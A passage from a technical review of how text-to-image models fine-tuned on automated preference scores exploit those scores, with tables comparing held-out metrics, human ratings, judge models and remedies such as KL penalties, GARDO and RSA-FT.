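| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 40 |

Guessing would get 101 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. HPS is therefore indistinguishable from guessing. The aesthetic predictor is 2.4 standard deviations below chance, so it probably tends to score the faulty images higher in this set. ImageReward is clearly better than chance but wrong on nearly a third of the pairs.

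Counting a tie as half a point makes quite different scores look alike. Grounding DINO is only five points ahead of HPS, but it tied on 143 pairs and was right on 46 (78%) of the 59 where it gave different scores. In training, a tie doesn't push the generator towards either image, whereas HPS pushes it towards one of them on every pair, and nearly half the time towards the faulty one.

To see what this means for a model that optimises the score, suppose half of its images are faulty. For each prompt it makes two images, keeps the higher-scoring one, learns to produce images like the ones it kept, and repeats. If $p$ is the share of faulty images and $a$ the accuracy in the table, the share after one round is

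$$p'=p^2+2p(1-p)(1-a)$$

After five rounds, the share of faulty images is 13% with ImageReward, 41% with HPS and 70% with the aesthetic predictor. This assumes that each score's accuracy stays the same throughout, which is optimistic because optimisation tends to find images that the score overrates.

An important weakness of the test is that the two images in a pair are separate generations, so they can differ in much more than the artefact. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the clean image 0.227 and the faulty one 0.290, but ORM also rated the faulty image as a better match to the prompt. That better match, or the colours, may have raised its HPS score. The test therefore shows that an artefact often fails to decide the score, but the scores may still take some account of artefacts. A better test would edit an extra limb into an otherwise identical image. The original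 test is still fairly realistic for predicting the effect of training, because training also compares images that differ in many ways at once.

The results from training are consistent with the test. Hong and colleagues saw artefacts under all four of their reward settings, including HPS and Grounding DINO combined. One image merged a human body with a bear's head. They report that none of the four settings changed the score of either size of Janus-Pro by more than 0.03 on EvalAlign, the faithfulness benchmark. ArtifactReward, a model they built to detect artefacts, got 80% on the test's pairs, so artefacts are not inherently hard for a model to recognise.

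### A shared preference for attractive faces

Scores can also agree because they share a bias. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) used an image-editing model to strengthen or weaken 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 celebrity portraits, which gave 16,000 images. The paper then correlated the strength of each edit with the change in score. "Attractive" had the strongest correlation of all 40 attributes for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS, another preference score (0.49). For ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30.

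If training on either PickScore or HPSv3 made every face more attractive, the other score would probably rise too, so a held-out test using this otherwise sensible pair could miss the fault. Mannering and colleagues found that generators tuned on preferences shifted faces towards looking younger and more feminine, and could override prompts asking for an unattractive face. The cause is less certain than it appears from the correlations, because an edit that makes a face more "attractive" may also change the subject's apparent age or make-up.

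### Images that all look alike

A preference score rates one image at a time, so its average does not measure how much the images differ. If four images score 0.28, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31, replacing them all with copies of the last one raises the average from 0.295 to 0.31. The joint domination rate also counts images one by one, so it does not measure variety either.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, call this loss of variety "preference mode collapse". They trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 and tested it on DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different things. A quarter describe people of various ages and ethnicities, and the rest vary the painting style, the objects and their number, or the lighting and colour.

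| Model | HPSv2.1 (optimised) | ImageReward | GenEval | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 1.670 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 1.664 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 1.703 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |

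Flow-GRPO raised ImageReward slightly and left PickScore almost unchanged, so neither held-out score reflected the fall in style coverage by three-quarters and in tonal range by more than half. GenEval also fell, which would have alerted a careful reader to a problem, but not to the loss of variety. People noticed that loss too. When 20 evaluators chose which of five models best delivered the requested variety in lighting and colour, they picked Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time and the untrained FLUX 26.7%.

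The face measure is the easiest to reproduce. A face-recognition network turns each face into a vector $v_i$, and the measure is the average cosine between all pairs of vectors:

$$\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

For example, three faces might have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). All have length 1, so the cosines between them are their dot products, 0.8, 0 and 0.6. The average cosine is 0.47, and subtracting it from one gives a mean pairwise distance of 0.53. If training moved the vectors to (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.8, 0.6), the cosines would be 0.96, 0.80 and 0.94, and the mean distance would shrink to 0.10.

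With 800 images there are 319,600 pairs, but a program doesn't have to compute the cosine for each one. If all $N$ image vectors have length 1 and $\bar v$ is their average, the mean cosine over all pairs equals $(N\|\bar v\|^2-1)/(N-1)$.

The same calculation works with any image embedding, but the embedding determines what kind of variety is measured. A face-recognition network, for example, ignores the background. One measure is rarely enough to show whether a fault has been fixed. When Chen and colleagues added CLIP to the reward, Flow-GRPO's face similarity returned to 0.276, about the same as the original model's, but its tonal range was still only 0.316.

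Errors can also increase measured variety. The layout measure compares the positions of objects in images made from the same prompt, and it counts an object with no counterpart in the other image as a difference. If the prompt asks for four boats and a model draws three in one image and five in the next, its variety score therefore goes up.

DivGenBench mostly compares images made from different prompts. Someone who generates ten images from one prompt and picks a favourite needs variety between random seeds, so a test for that use should compute the distance between images from the same prompt and then average over prompts.

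### Running a blind comparison

The most direct check for the remaining faults is to show people an image from each model and ask which is better. The evaluator should draw the prompts at random from a set not used in training, fix the seeds in advance and show every resulting pair. The raters shouldn't know which model made which image, and the left-right order should vary at random.

Annotators need separate questions about image quality and prompt-following. The comparison in *HPSv3++* asked for the image that "better matches the prompt and exhibits better overall visual quality", so its 77.5% win rate doesn't show which of the two improved, or how annotators chose when one image matched the prompt and the other looked better. *BAFIS* (2026), a study of occupational bias in image models, took separate votes on bias, quality and prompt-matching in 459 comparisons. The separate votes showed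 that participants rated DALL·E 3 lower than FLUX.1-dev on image quality, but agreed with the study's automated analysis on bias and prompt-matching.

The wording of the question also matters. Mannering and colleagues had 47 people rank sets of four portraits that they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Some ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Among the real photographs, both groups tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, and the tendency was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). Asking about fidelity reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. But participants rated attractiveness after ranking the portraits, so liking a photograph may have made the face in it seem more attractive.

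Even a good question should be put to more than one rater. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, one author labelled every pair alone, so we can't tell whether other raters would have agreed.

Agreement between raters is often modest. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people scored the same generated images using the same written criteria, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.39. Low agreement may mean that the question is vague, that the images are nearly equal, or that tastes differ. Adding raters per pair can help show which of these is the cause, but it is a poor substitute for adding prompts.

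### How many comparisons are enough?

If raters prefer the new model in 60 of 100 pairs, the usual 95% interval is

$$0.60\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{100}}=0.60\pm0.096$$

or roughly 50% to 70%. The new model could be much better or hardly better at all. If the two models were really equal, a split at least this uneven would still happen 5.7% of the time. Halving the interval takes four times as many pairs. Someone who expects a true win rate of 60% needs about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of telling it from 50%.

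Several votes on one pair are not independent, because some pairs have an obvious winner. The *HPSv3++* study had 12 annotators and 100 prompts. If each annotator judged every prompt, there were 1,200 votes, and treating them all as independent gives a margin of error of 2.4 points. If the annotators always agreed, there would be only 100 independent results, and the margin would be 8 points. The 77.5% result is far above a tie with either margin, but a result like 54% would be clearly above a tie only with the narrower one. Resampling whole prompts, with all their votes, gives a margin that accounts for the dependence between votes.

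Raters should be able to declare a tie, and the results should include the ties. Suppose a model has 42 wins, 28 losses and 30 ties. Its win rate is 60% if ties are dropped and 57% if each tie counts as half a win. With only 70 decided pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% figure runs from about 49% to 71%.

### Where raters and scores disagreed

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, ran one of the larger human evaluations of optimised image models. They tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with several methods. One was their own, SRPO, which rewards the difference between an image's scores under a desirable and an undesirable description. Five annotators rated the images for each of 500 prompts on a four-level scale. The last column shows how often they gave the top rating overall.

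| Model | Aesthetic predictor v2.5 | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 | Rated excellent (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1-dev | 5.867 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 0.289 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 5.903 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 0.298 | 3.1 |
| DanceGRPO | 6.022 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 0.297 | 3.7 |
| SRPO | 6.194 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 0.289 | 29.4 |

ReFL and DanceGRPO raised all four scores, including three not used in training, yet annotators rated their images excellent less often than the original model's. SRPO left HPSv2.1 and ImageReward unchanged, but annotators rated its images excellent more than five times as often as the original model's. Anyone choosing a model by HPSv2.1 or ImageReward would have passed over SRPO, even though annotators liked it best by far.

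SRPO's gain is far too large to be chance, but DanceGRPO's fall from 5.3% to 3.7% is less certain. That fall is about 2.7 standard errors if all 2,500 ratings are independent, but only 1.2 if the five ratings of each prompt always agree. However, SRPO's developers ran the study, and they trained SRPO specifically towards realism, one of the qualities the annotators rated. Chen and colleagues' study offers some outside support. Their own method won, but SRPO came second of five models for preserving detail, even though it scored below the original FLUX on HPSv2.1 and ImageReward in their measurements.

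Sometimes a held-out score moves in the right direction but far too little. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, tested FLUX.1-dev after Flow-GRPO had trained it on the accuracy of lettering. They asked people to choose between the original model, their own model and two stages of the Flow-GRPO run:

| Model (lettering accuracy) | Best quality (%) | Best match to prompt (%) | UnifiedReward, coherence | UnifiedReward, style |
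| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1-dev | 33.1 | 26.7 | 3.76 | 3.26 |
| GDRO (0.87) | 33.8 | 33.1 | 3.74 | 3.24 |
| Flow-GRPO (0.87) | 17.9 | 16.9 | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| Flow-GRPO (0.95) | 8.1 | 9.5 | 3.71 | 3.05 |

By the end of the run, raters chose Flow-GRPO's image for quality about a quarter as often as the original model's, yet UnifiedReward's coherence score had dropped by only 1.3% and its style score by 6%. The raters could hardly see the better lettering that a reader might think justified those small drops. In 83% of cases they called the trained models tied on text accuracy, even though one scored 0.95 and the others 0.87.

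Raters and scores sometimes agree. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), a model trained on ImageReward had the highest aesthetic score and the highest human preference rate among the methods tested. It is hard to say how often this happens, since researchers who propose a new method have a reason to show competing methods failing.

### Multimodal models as judges

A vision-language model can answer the same questions as a human rater at much lower cost. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that these models judge better when they compare two images than when they rate each one separately. On pairs of generated images with human votes, Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people 49.1% of the time when rating images separately and 60.5% when comparing them directly. The best judge tested on this task, a version of UnifiedReward, reached 67.0%. Direct comparison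 also gave more repeatable verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when runs match perfectly, was 0.86 across five runs with direct comparison and 0.73 with separate ratings.

Li and colleagues also report that, for image editing, comparing images directly raised the correlation with LMArena, a public voting leaderboard, from 0.36 to 0.86. This increase overstates the benefit of direct comparison, because most of the separate ratings came from other papers' published results, and differences between those papers' tests could have lowered the 0.36. On tasks that combine several reference images, the correlation with LMArena was 0.50.

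A judge can look worse than it is when measured by its agreement with individual people. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge's scores for generated images correlated at 0.58 with the average of three human raters. This is above the raters' agreement with one another, 0.39, which the paper calls the practical ceiling for a judge, because averaging three raters removes some of their individual noise. If all raters are equally reliable, a fourth person would correlate at about 0.50 with the average of three, and a perfect judge at about 0.81. By that standard, the judge did slightly better than one more person would, at least for those images.

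Judges have their own biases. *GenArena* lists overconfidence and preferences for a particular position and for the judge's own output. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a study of text judges, describes the usual remedy for position bias, judging every pair twice with the order swapped. A cautious way to combine the two verdicts is to count a win only when they agree and a tie otherwise. Swapping the order doesn't correct the other biases in *GenArena*'s list, or the faults that *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) adds for judges that take images. One of its tests is how these judges respond to an image that the task doesn't need.

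A judge such as GPT-4 can still catch a bias that preference scores share. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) trained two inpainting models, which fill in missing parts of a picture, on data ranked by various scores. Training on HPSv2's rankings beat most of the alternatives on the public preference scores. GPT-4's ratings matched this result for one model, but for the other they were much higher after training on PickScore's rankings than on HPSv2's. This suggests that HPSv2 shares biases with some of the other scores, though GPT-4 could also have been wrong.

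### Public voting leaderboards

On a voting leaderboard such as LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees images from two unnamed models and picks one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, in which a lead of $D$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$, or 64% for a lead of 100 points. According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), LMArena has millions of votes on more than 50 image models, and Alibaba's AI Arena requires at least 10,000 comparisons before it lists a model. With 10,000 votes, the margin of error on a win rate is about one percentage point.

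A large number of votes reduces sampling error but doesn't remove a bias that the voters share. Mannering and colleagues simulated a leaderboard from their participants' rankings. When they matched more attractive generated faces against less attractive real photographs, the generated faces led by 124 Elo points, a win rate of 67%. When the real faces were the more attractive ones, they led by only 12 points, though the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. The simulation's stated error of 0.6 points covers only the random order of the matches. With only 47 participants, the real uncertainty is much larger.

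Leaderboards also don't measure variety, because each vote compares one image from each model. They are of little use for checking a fine-tuning run either, because that requires comparing checkpoints that haven't been submitted.

For new image models, though, developers use them in place of preference scores. The technical report *Z-Image* (2025) gives its model's Elo ratings on two leaderboards and says that automated metrics "frequently misalign with human perception". Fine-tuning work has changed less. *CAST* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for diffusion models still relies mainly on preference scores such as PickScore and HPSv2, and argues that these no longer separate strong models. On 307,772 images from four recent generators, the average PickScore ranged only from 0.887 to 0.907, while GenEval 2, a newer test of whether each requested element appears, ranged from 0.734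 to 0.829.

The comparison makes PickScore look worse than it is, because the two scales have different spreads. Based on the variation *CAST* reports, the gap between the best and worst generators is about 0.5 of the standard deviation across images on PickScore and 0.6 on GenEval 2. PickScore therefore separates the four generators nearly as well as GenEval 2 does, but this doesn't show that it ranks them in the order people would.

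## Training on a score with less exploitation

Developers can reduce exploitation by limiting how far training moves the generator, changing how training responds to the score, adding other scores that don't overrate the same images, or correcting the score's mistakes. Most of the remedies below have improved held-out scores in at least one experiment, though usually one run by the people who proposed the remedy.

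### Staying close to the starting model

The easiest remedy is early stopping, which means saving checkpoints during training and keeping one from before the images got worse. This gives a smaller gain on the optimised score, and someone has to notice when the images got worse. Zhang and colleagues object that DDPO and AlignProp rely on a person inspecting images for this, which is hard to do at scale.

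Simple statistics may not be able to replace a person in detecting exploitation. In the single-prompt test in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, the distributions of all four training scores jumped away from their reference distributions when exploitation of HPS began at step 200. The KL divergence for HPS rose from 9.2 to 20.0 but fell to 5.3 by step 300, so anyone who checked only then would have seen no warning. The jump also didn't show which score was being exploited.

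A falling held-out score is a more direct warning, but when to stop can depend on which held-out score is used. In the DiffusionNFT run with a KL penalty described earlier, HPSv3 was still well above its starting value after 400 steps, while the aesthetic predictor's score had already dropped below where it started.

The counting test described earlier shows how much a KL penalty can slow learning. He and colleagues also ran it with two strengths of penalty and with eleven objects. The table shows how often each model got the count right, for the one to nine objects used in training and for the larger numbers:

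| Training, 2,000 steps | Counts used in training (%) | Ten objects (%) | Eleven objects (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.04$ | 41 | 9 | 7 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.01$ | 56 | 27 | 15 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 77 | 28 | 15 |
| GARDO | 77 | 38 | 18 |

On the counts used in training, GRPO gained 49 points without a penalty, 28 with the lighter penalty and 13 with the stronger one. On ten and eleven objects, it did almost as well with the lighter penalty as without one. Every run had the same number of steps, so longer training might close some of these gaps.

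### GARDO's selective penalty

GARDO, the method that He and colleagues propose, penalises only the images whose optimised score looks too high. It compares each image's rank on the optimised score with its ranks on the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward:

$$U=w_{\text{optimised}}-\tfrac12\left(w_{\text{aesthetic}}+w_{\text{ImageReward}}\right)$$

Here $w$ is the share of the batch that the image outscores on a given score. An image that outscores 90% of the batch on lettering, 20% on the aesthetic predictor and 30% on ImageReward has $U=0.90-(0.20+0.30)/2=0.65$. GARDO applies a KL penalty with $\beta=0.04$ to roughly the 10% of images with the highest $U$ and does not penalize the rest.

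Because $U$ depends only on ranks, it misses faults that affect the whole batch. If every image loses a point on the aesthetic predictor, no rank changes. GARDO also uses $U$ to adjust the share of images it penalises, raising the share when the batch's average $U$ goes above its recent range and lowering it when the average goes below. But in any ranking without ties, the average image beats just under half of the batch, so the average $U$ is always zero. As described, the rule can respond only to ties. For example, when more images tie at a perfect score for lettering, the average falls and GARDO penalises fewer images, regardless of how good they look.

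GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator at least every 100 steps, so that an outdated reference doesn't hold back learning. The penalty then limits how fast the generator moves, but not how far it can go in the end. To see why, suppose that the penalty covered every image and that training reached the optimum before each replacement. Each round would multiply the probabilities by $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$, and after $n$ rounds the result would be

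$$p_n(x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{n\tilde R(x)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for a single round with a penalty of $\beta/n$, so twenty rounds with a penalty of 0.04 would be equivalent to one with a penalty of 0.002. Real rounds presumably stop well short of the optimum, so the actual drift should be smaller.

The last part of GARDO is meant to keep the images varied. It multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by the distance to its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with the image network DINOv3. This probably shrinks the rewards of diverse images, although He and colleagues describe it as amplifying them. If the reported diversity of 21.84 is in hundredths, the original model's images for one prompt are about 0.22 apart on average, and nearest neighbours are closer still. Positive advantages would then shrink to less than a quarter of their size, while negative ones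 would stay the same. Unless the code rescales the distances, the model learns mostly by moving away from below-average images, which may itself help to preserve variety.

He and colleagues list five scores as unseen: the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv3. Two of these, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, help to choose which images GARDO penalises, so only the other three are clean tests. The diversity measure isn't clean either, because it uses DINOv3. The table gives the clean scores:

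| Training | Optimised score | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | GenEval 0.63; lettering 0.58 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 |
| GRPO on GenEval, 2,000 steps | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity step, 2,000 steps | 0.95 | 22.1 | 28.6 | 8.61 |
| GARDO on GenEval, 2,000 steps | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 |
| GRPO on lettering, 600 steps | 0.93 | 21.82 | 27.9 | 8.11 |
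| GARDO on lettering, 600 steps | 0.92 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.75 |
| GARDO on lettering, 1,400 steps | 0.96 | 22.31 | 28.7 | 9.51 |

This is good evidence that GARDO avoids most of the damage, because the GenEval runs reached the same optimised score. Unpenalised GRPO lost 2.97 points of HPSv3. The selective penalty and moving reference avoided 1.88 points of that loss, and the diversity step avoided another 0.66. GARDO still ended slightly below the original model on PickScore and HPSv3, so the GenEval run doesn't show that overall image quality improved. The lettering run was level with the original model after 600 steps and slightly below it after 1,400, as one would expect if the moving reference allows a slow drift.

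GARDO did better when He and colleagues combined it with DiffusionNFT. After 400 steps, the combination reached 0.95 on GenEval, with a PickScore of 22.59 and an HPSv3 score of 12.17, both above the original model's. However, diversity fell from 21.84 to 14.57, even though part of GARDO is meant to protect it.

### Changing the training signal

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which inflates meaningless differences between them. Leaving out this division requires no extra computation. Without a KL penalty, though, leaving it out did little for HPSv3 in He and colleagues' GenEval run, as described earlier. After training on lettering, HPSv3 was 8.11 with the division and 8.32 without it, both far below the original model's 9.70. In each run, leaving out the division lowered the optimised score by only 0.01.

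Dropping the division has the side effect of giving rare successes much less weight, which could matter for difficult prompts. Suppose a score is 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one. If only one of 24 images is correct, its advantage is 4.8 with the division and 0.96 without. If half are correct, each correct image's advantage is 1.0 with the division and 0.5 without.

Pref-GRPO instead has a preference model compare the images in pairs, and rewards each image by its win rate within the group. He and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and works only with preference models, though they did not include Pref-GRPO in their own comparison of methods. The number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the group, and a group of 24 images has 276.

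Win rates alone don't remove the noise either. In the earlier example, four images had HPSv2 scores between 0.2800 and 0.2803. If the higher score always wins, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as before. Any benefit has to come from a model that judges better when it sees two images side by side, which is plausible because vision-language models in the GenArena tests agreed with people more often that way.

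A different approach is to smooth the score. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare exploitation to an adversarial attack, because a tiny change to an image can sharply raise its score. Their method, RSA-FT, rewards an image according to the lowest score among very similar images. It estimates that minimum by taking one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. With $g$ for the score's gradient with respect to the image,

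$$r\!\left(x-\rho\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)\approx r(x)-\rho\|g\|$$

so images on steep parts of the score lose the most. With $\rho=0.01$, an image with a score of 0.30 and a gradient of length 5 drops to 0.25, while one with a score of 0.28 and a gradient of length 1 drops only to 0.27 and now ranks higher. RSA-FT also takes a similar step in the generator's weights before it computes each update.

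In support, Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and found that PickScore and ImageReward were lower when the score was steeper, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. But these measurements come from successive points in training, so anything that rose steadily during the run would correlate with a falling score. The comparisons of trained models are more informative. These are some of their results on the HPD benchmark:

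| Generator | Training on HPSv2 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |
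| Stable Diffusion 3 | None | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | ReFL | 31.22 | 22.37 | 1.151 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | ReFL with RSA-FT | 31.43 | 22.41 | 1.168 |

RSA-FT raised both held-out scores in every pair. It also raised HPSv2.1, the optimised score, so the pairs don't compare held-out scores at equal HPSv2.1. AlignProp improved most, but ReFL without RSA-FT still beat AlignProp with it on all three scores. RSA-FT may therefore have helped partly by fixing a weak training run. On Stable Diffusion 3, RSA-FT only brought PickScore back to the original model's level.

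Seventeen annotators compared models trained with and without RSA-FT. They preferred the RSA-FT versions 57% to 65% of the time for appearance and 57% to 68% of the time for matching the prompt, but Kim and Sim say the study is too small to be conclusive. Their paper also contains errors, such as listing the ImageReward result for DRTune, another training method, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 as 1.452 in a table and 0.903 in the text.

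It is also unclear why the step in image space has much effect. A 512 × 512 image has 786,432 colour values, so if $\rho=0.01$ is the total length of the step, each value typically changes by hundreds of times less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Smoothing over such a small distance could remove narrow spikes in the score but not a broad bias, such as HPSv2's preference for saturated colour. RSA-FT also needs the score's gradient, and it roughly doubles the computation per update because the generator has to produce each image again with the altered weights.

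Zhang and colleagues blame part of the problem on the critic, a small network that TDPO trains alongside the generator. The critic predicts the final score from a partly finished image, and TDPO rewards each step by the difference between the final score and this prediction. They argue that the critic overfits to data from early in training. Their variant, TDPO-R, periodically resets the critic's active neurons, meaning those with non-zero output. In a run trained on the aesthetic predictor, TDPO-R achieved a higher ImageReward score at the same aesthetic score than either plain TDPO or TDPO with a KL penalty.

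Resetting all the critic's neurons gave a lower ImageReward score than resetting none. Dormant neurons output nothing, so resetting only the active ones should erase about as much of the critic's knowledge as resetting them all. The main difference is that a full reset brings the dormant neurons back into use. Resetting only the active neurons may therefore help because it leaves the critic with fewer working neurons. Training a smaller critic from the start would test this. The resets take very little computation, but they can't be used with GRPO, which has no critic.

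### Adding scores

Training on several scores helps if they don't overrate the same images. The simplest way is to optimise a weighted sum, but someone has to choose the weights, and trying five values for each of four weights takes 625 training runs. The extra scores can also slow down learning. When He and colleagues gave lettering a weight of 80%, and an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward 10% each, lettering improved much more slowly than with GARDO, which uses the same two extra scores only to decide which images to penalise.

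*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* avoids choosing weights. Before training, it generates 50 images for each prompt, scores them on ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS, and keeps the Pareto front, which is the set of images that no other image beats. One image beats another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. With two scores, an image at (0.5, 0.5) is dropped if there is another at (0.6, 0.6), but an image at (0.9, 0.3) is kept because both of the others are lower on the first score. Training then uses optimal transport to find the pairing of new images with points on the front that has the smallest total distance, and reduces that distance.

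GPT-4o checks for signs of exploitation every 100 steps. In the main run, it flagged HPS at step 200, so training resumed from step 100 without HPS. It flagged CLIP at step 600, and training resumed from step 500 without CLIP. From step 800, the targets for the two remaining scores, ICT and HP, came from the best images in the current batch instead of the precomputed ones.

PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor played no part in this training, so they can serve as held-out scores:

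| Training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 22.74 | 1.150 | 6.28 |
| HP alone | 22.77 | 1.169 | 6.29 |
| HPS alone | 22.69 | 1.179 | 6.34 |
| Weighted sums of four scores | 22.68 to 22.70 | 1.146 to 1.164 | 6.28 to 6.30 |
| Merged weights of four single-score models | 22.74 to 22.76 | 1.149 to 1.168 | 6.28 to 6.30 |
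| Pareto-guided method | 22.82 | 1.181 | 6.36 |

The Pareto-guided model has the highest average on all three, but the differences are tiny. Its average PickScore is 0.07 higher than the original model's. Put directly into the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference predicts that people would prefer its images to the original model's 52% of the time, but annotators preferred them 76% of the time. Against images from the model trained on HP alone, annotators preferred them only 61% of the time. With about 93 judgements, that is just over two standard errors above a tie, so HP alone may account for much of the improvement. Every weighted sum lowered PickScore slightly, which shows that adding scores does not guarantee better transfer.

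The checks by GPT-4o seem to matter more than the Pareto front. With precomputed targets but no checks, 7.35% of images beat the original model's on all four training scores, and about as many (7.23%) lost on all four. Adding the checks raised the wins to 14.89% and cut the losses to 4.29%. The extra computation is modest. Generating the initial images takes two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each step takes 3% longer than with a weighted sum.

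A score can also target a fault that the usual scores miss. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward by asking the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains artefacts. If $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities it gives to the two answers, the score is

$$\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

They didn't change the model's weights. Instead, an automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the question in response to mistakes on about 200 labelled images, and kept the versions that best separated clean images from faulty ones. They then trained Janus-Pro on HPS with and without ArtifactReward:

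| Model and training | WISE consistency | WISE realism | WISE aesthetic | WISE overall | EvalAlign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 | 0.757 |
| 1B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 | 0.930 |
| 7B, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 | 0.854 |
| 7B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 | 1.068 |

The overall WISE score is 70% consistency, 20% realism and 10% aesthetic quality. For the 1B model, the rise in realism adds 0.025 to the overall score, while the fall in aesthetic quality subtracts 0.006. ArtifactReward therefore seems to work as intended, though with some loss of aesthetic quality. EvalAlign, which barely changed under any of the usual rewards, also rose sharply. But vision-language models produced all of these ratings, and ArtifactReward is also a vision-language model, so they may miss the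 same flaws. Human votes on the trained models' images would show whether they do.

ArtifactReward's 80% accuracy on the 202 pairs described earlier calls for more caution, because those pairs may include images used to tune the question. Hong and colleagues don't describe a split between the tuning images and the test pairs. In the worst case, the 200 tuning images formed 100 of the test pairs and ArtifactReward got all 100 right. Its accuracy on the other 102 pairs would then be only 61%, below ImageReward's 68% on the full set. A perfect result on the tuning pairs is unlikely, because a short question can't memorise 200 images. The WISE and EvalAlign results don't have this problem because they don't use these pairs.

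### Improving the score itself

All of these remedies leave the optimised score's mistakes in place. A developer can correct those mistakes by retraining the score on the images that exploit it. The developer trains the generator, asks people to compare its new images with the original model's, adds their votes to the score's training data, retrains the score and starts again.

These votes are valuable because optimisation has already made the score's mistakes common. Suppose a fault appears in one ordinary image in a million. A dataset of 645,000 pairs contains at most 1.29 million images, so it would include only one or two examples. If training on the score makes the fault appear in half of the generator's images, 1,000 new comparisons would include about 500 examples. Comparing the new images with familiar ones would also let the votes determine the gap in score between the two groups.

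HPSv3++ uses a partial form of retraining. One stage trains on images from reinforcement learning runs, but without human labels. Full retraining requires new human votes in every round. Each new version can also have new faults, and its scores aren't comparable with the old version's.

Making the reward model larger needs no new votes. RewardDance does this, and uses the probability that the model gives to a particular answer as the score. He and colleagues object that a larger reward model is still vulnerable to unfamiliar images. HPSv3 gives some support to this objection, since it is much larger than the CLIP-based scores but shares their bias towards strong guidance and attractive faces.

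### Scores used in training cannot judge the result

Once a remedy uses a score in training, that score is no longer held out. The Pareto-guided method uses ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS, and the checks rule out GPT-4o as a judge. Three scores remain to test the Pareto-guided method, but two of them, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, share a backbone with CLIP and HPS. GARDO leaves more independent evidence, because neither of its extra scores uses HPSv3's backbone. Using a KL penalty, RSA-FT or TDPO-R's resets, or dropping the standard deviation, removes no held-out scores unless the developer tunes the settings on one.

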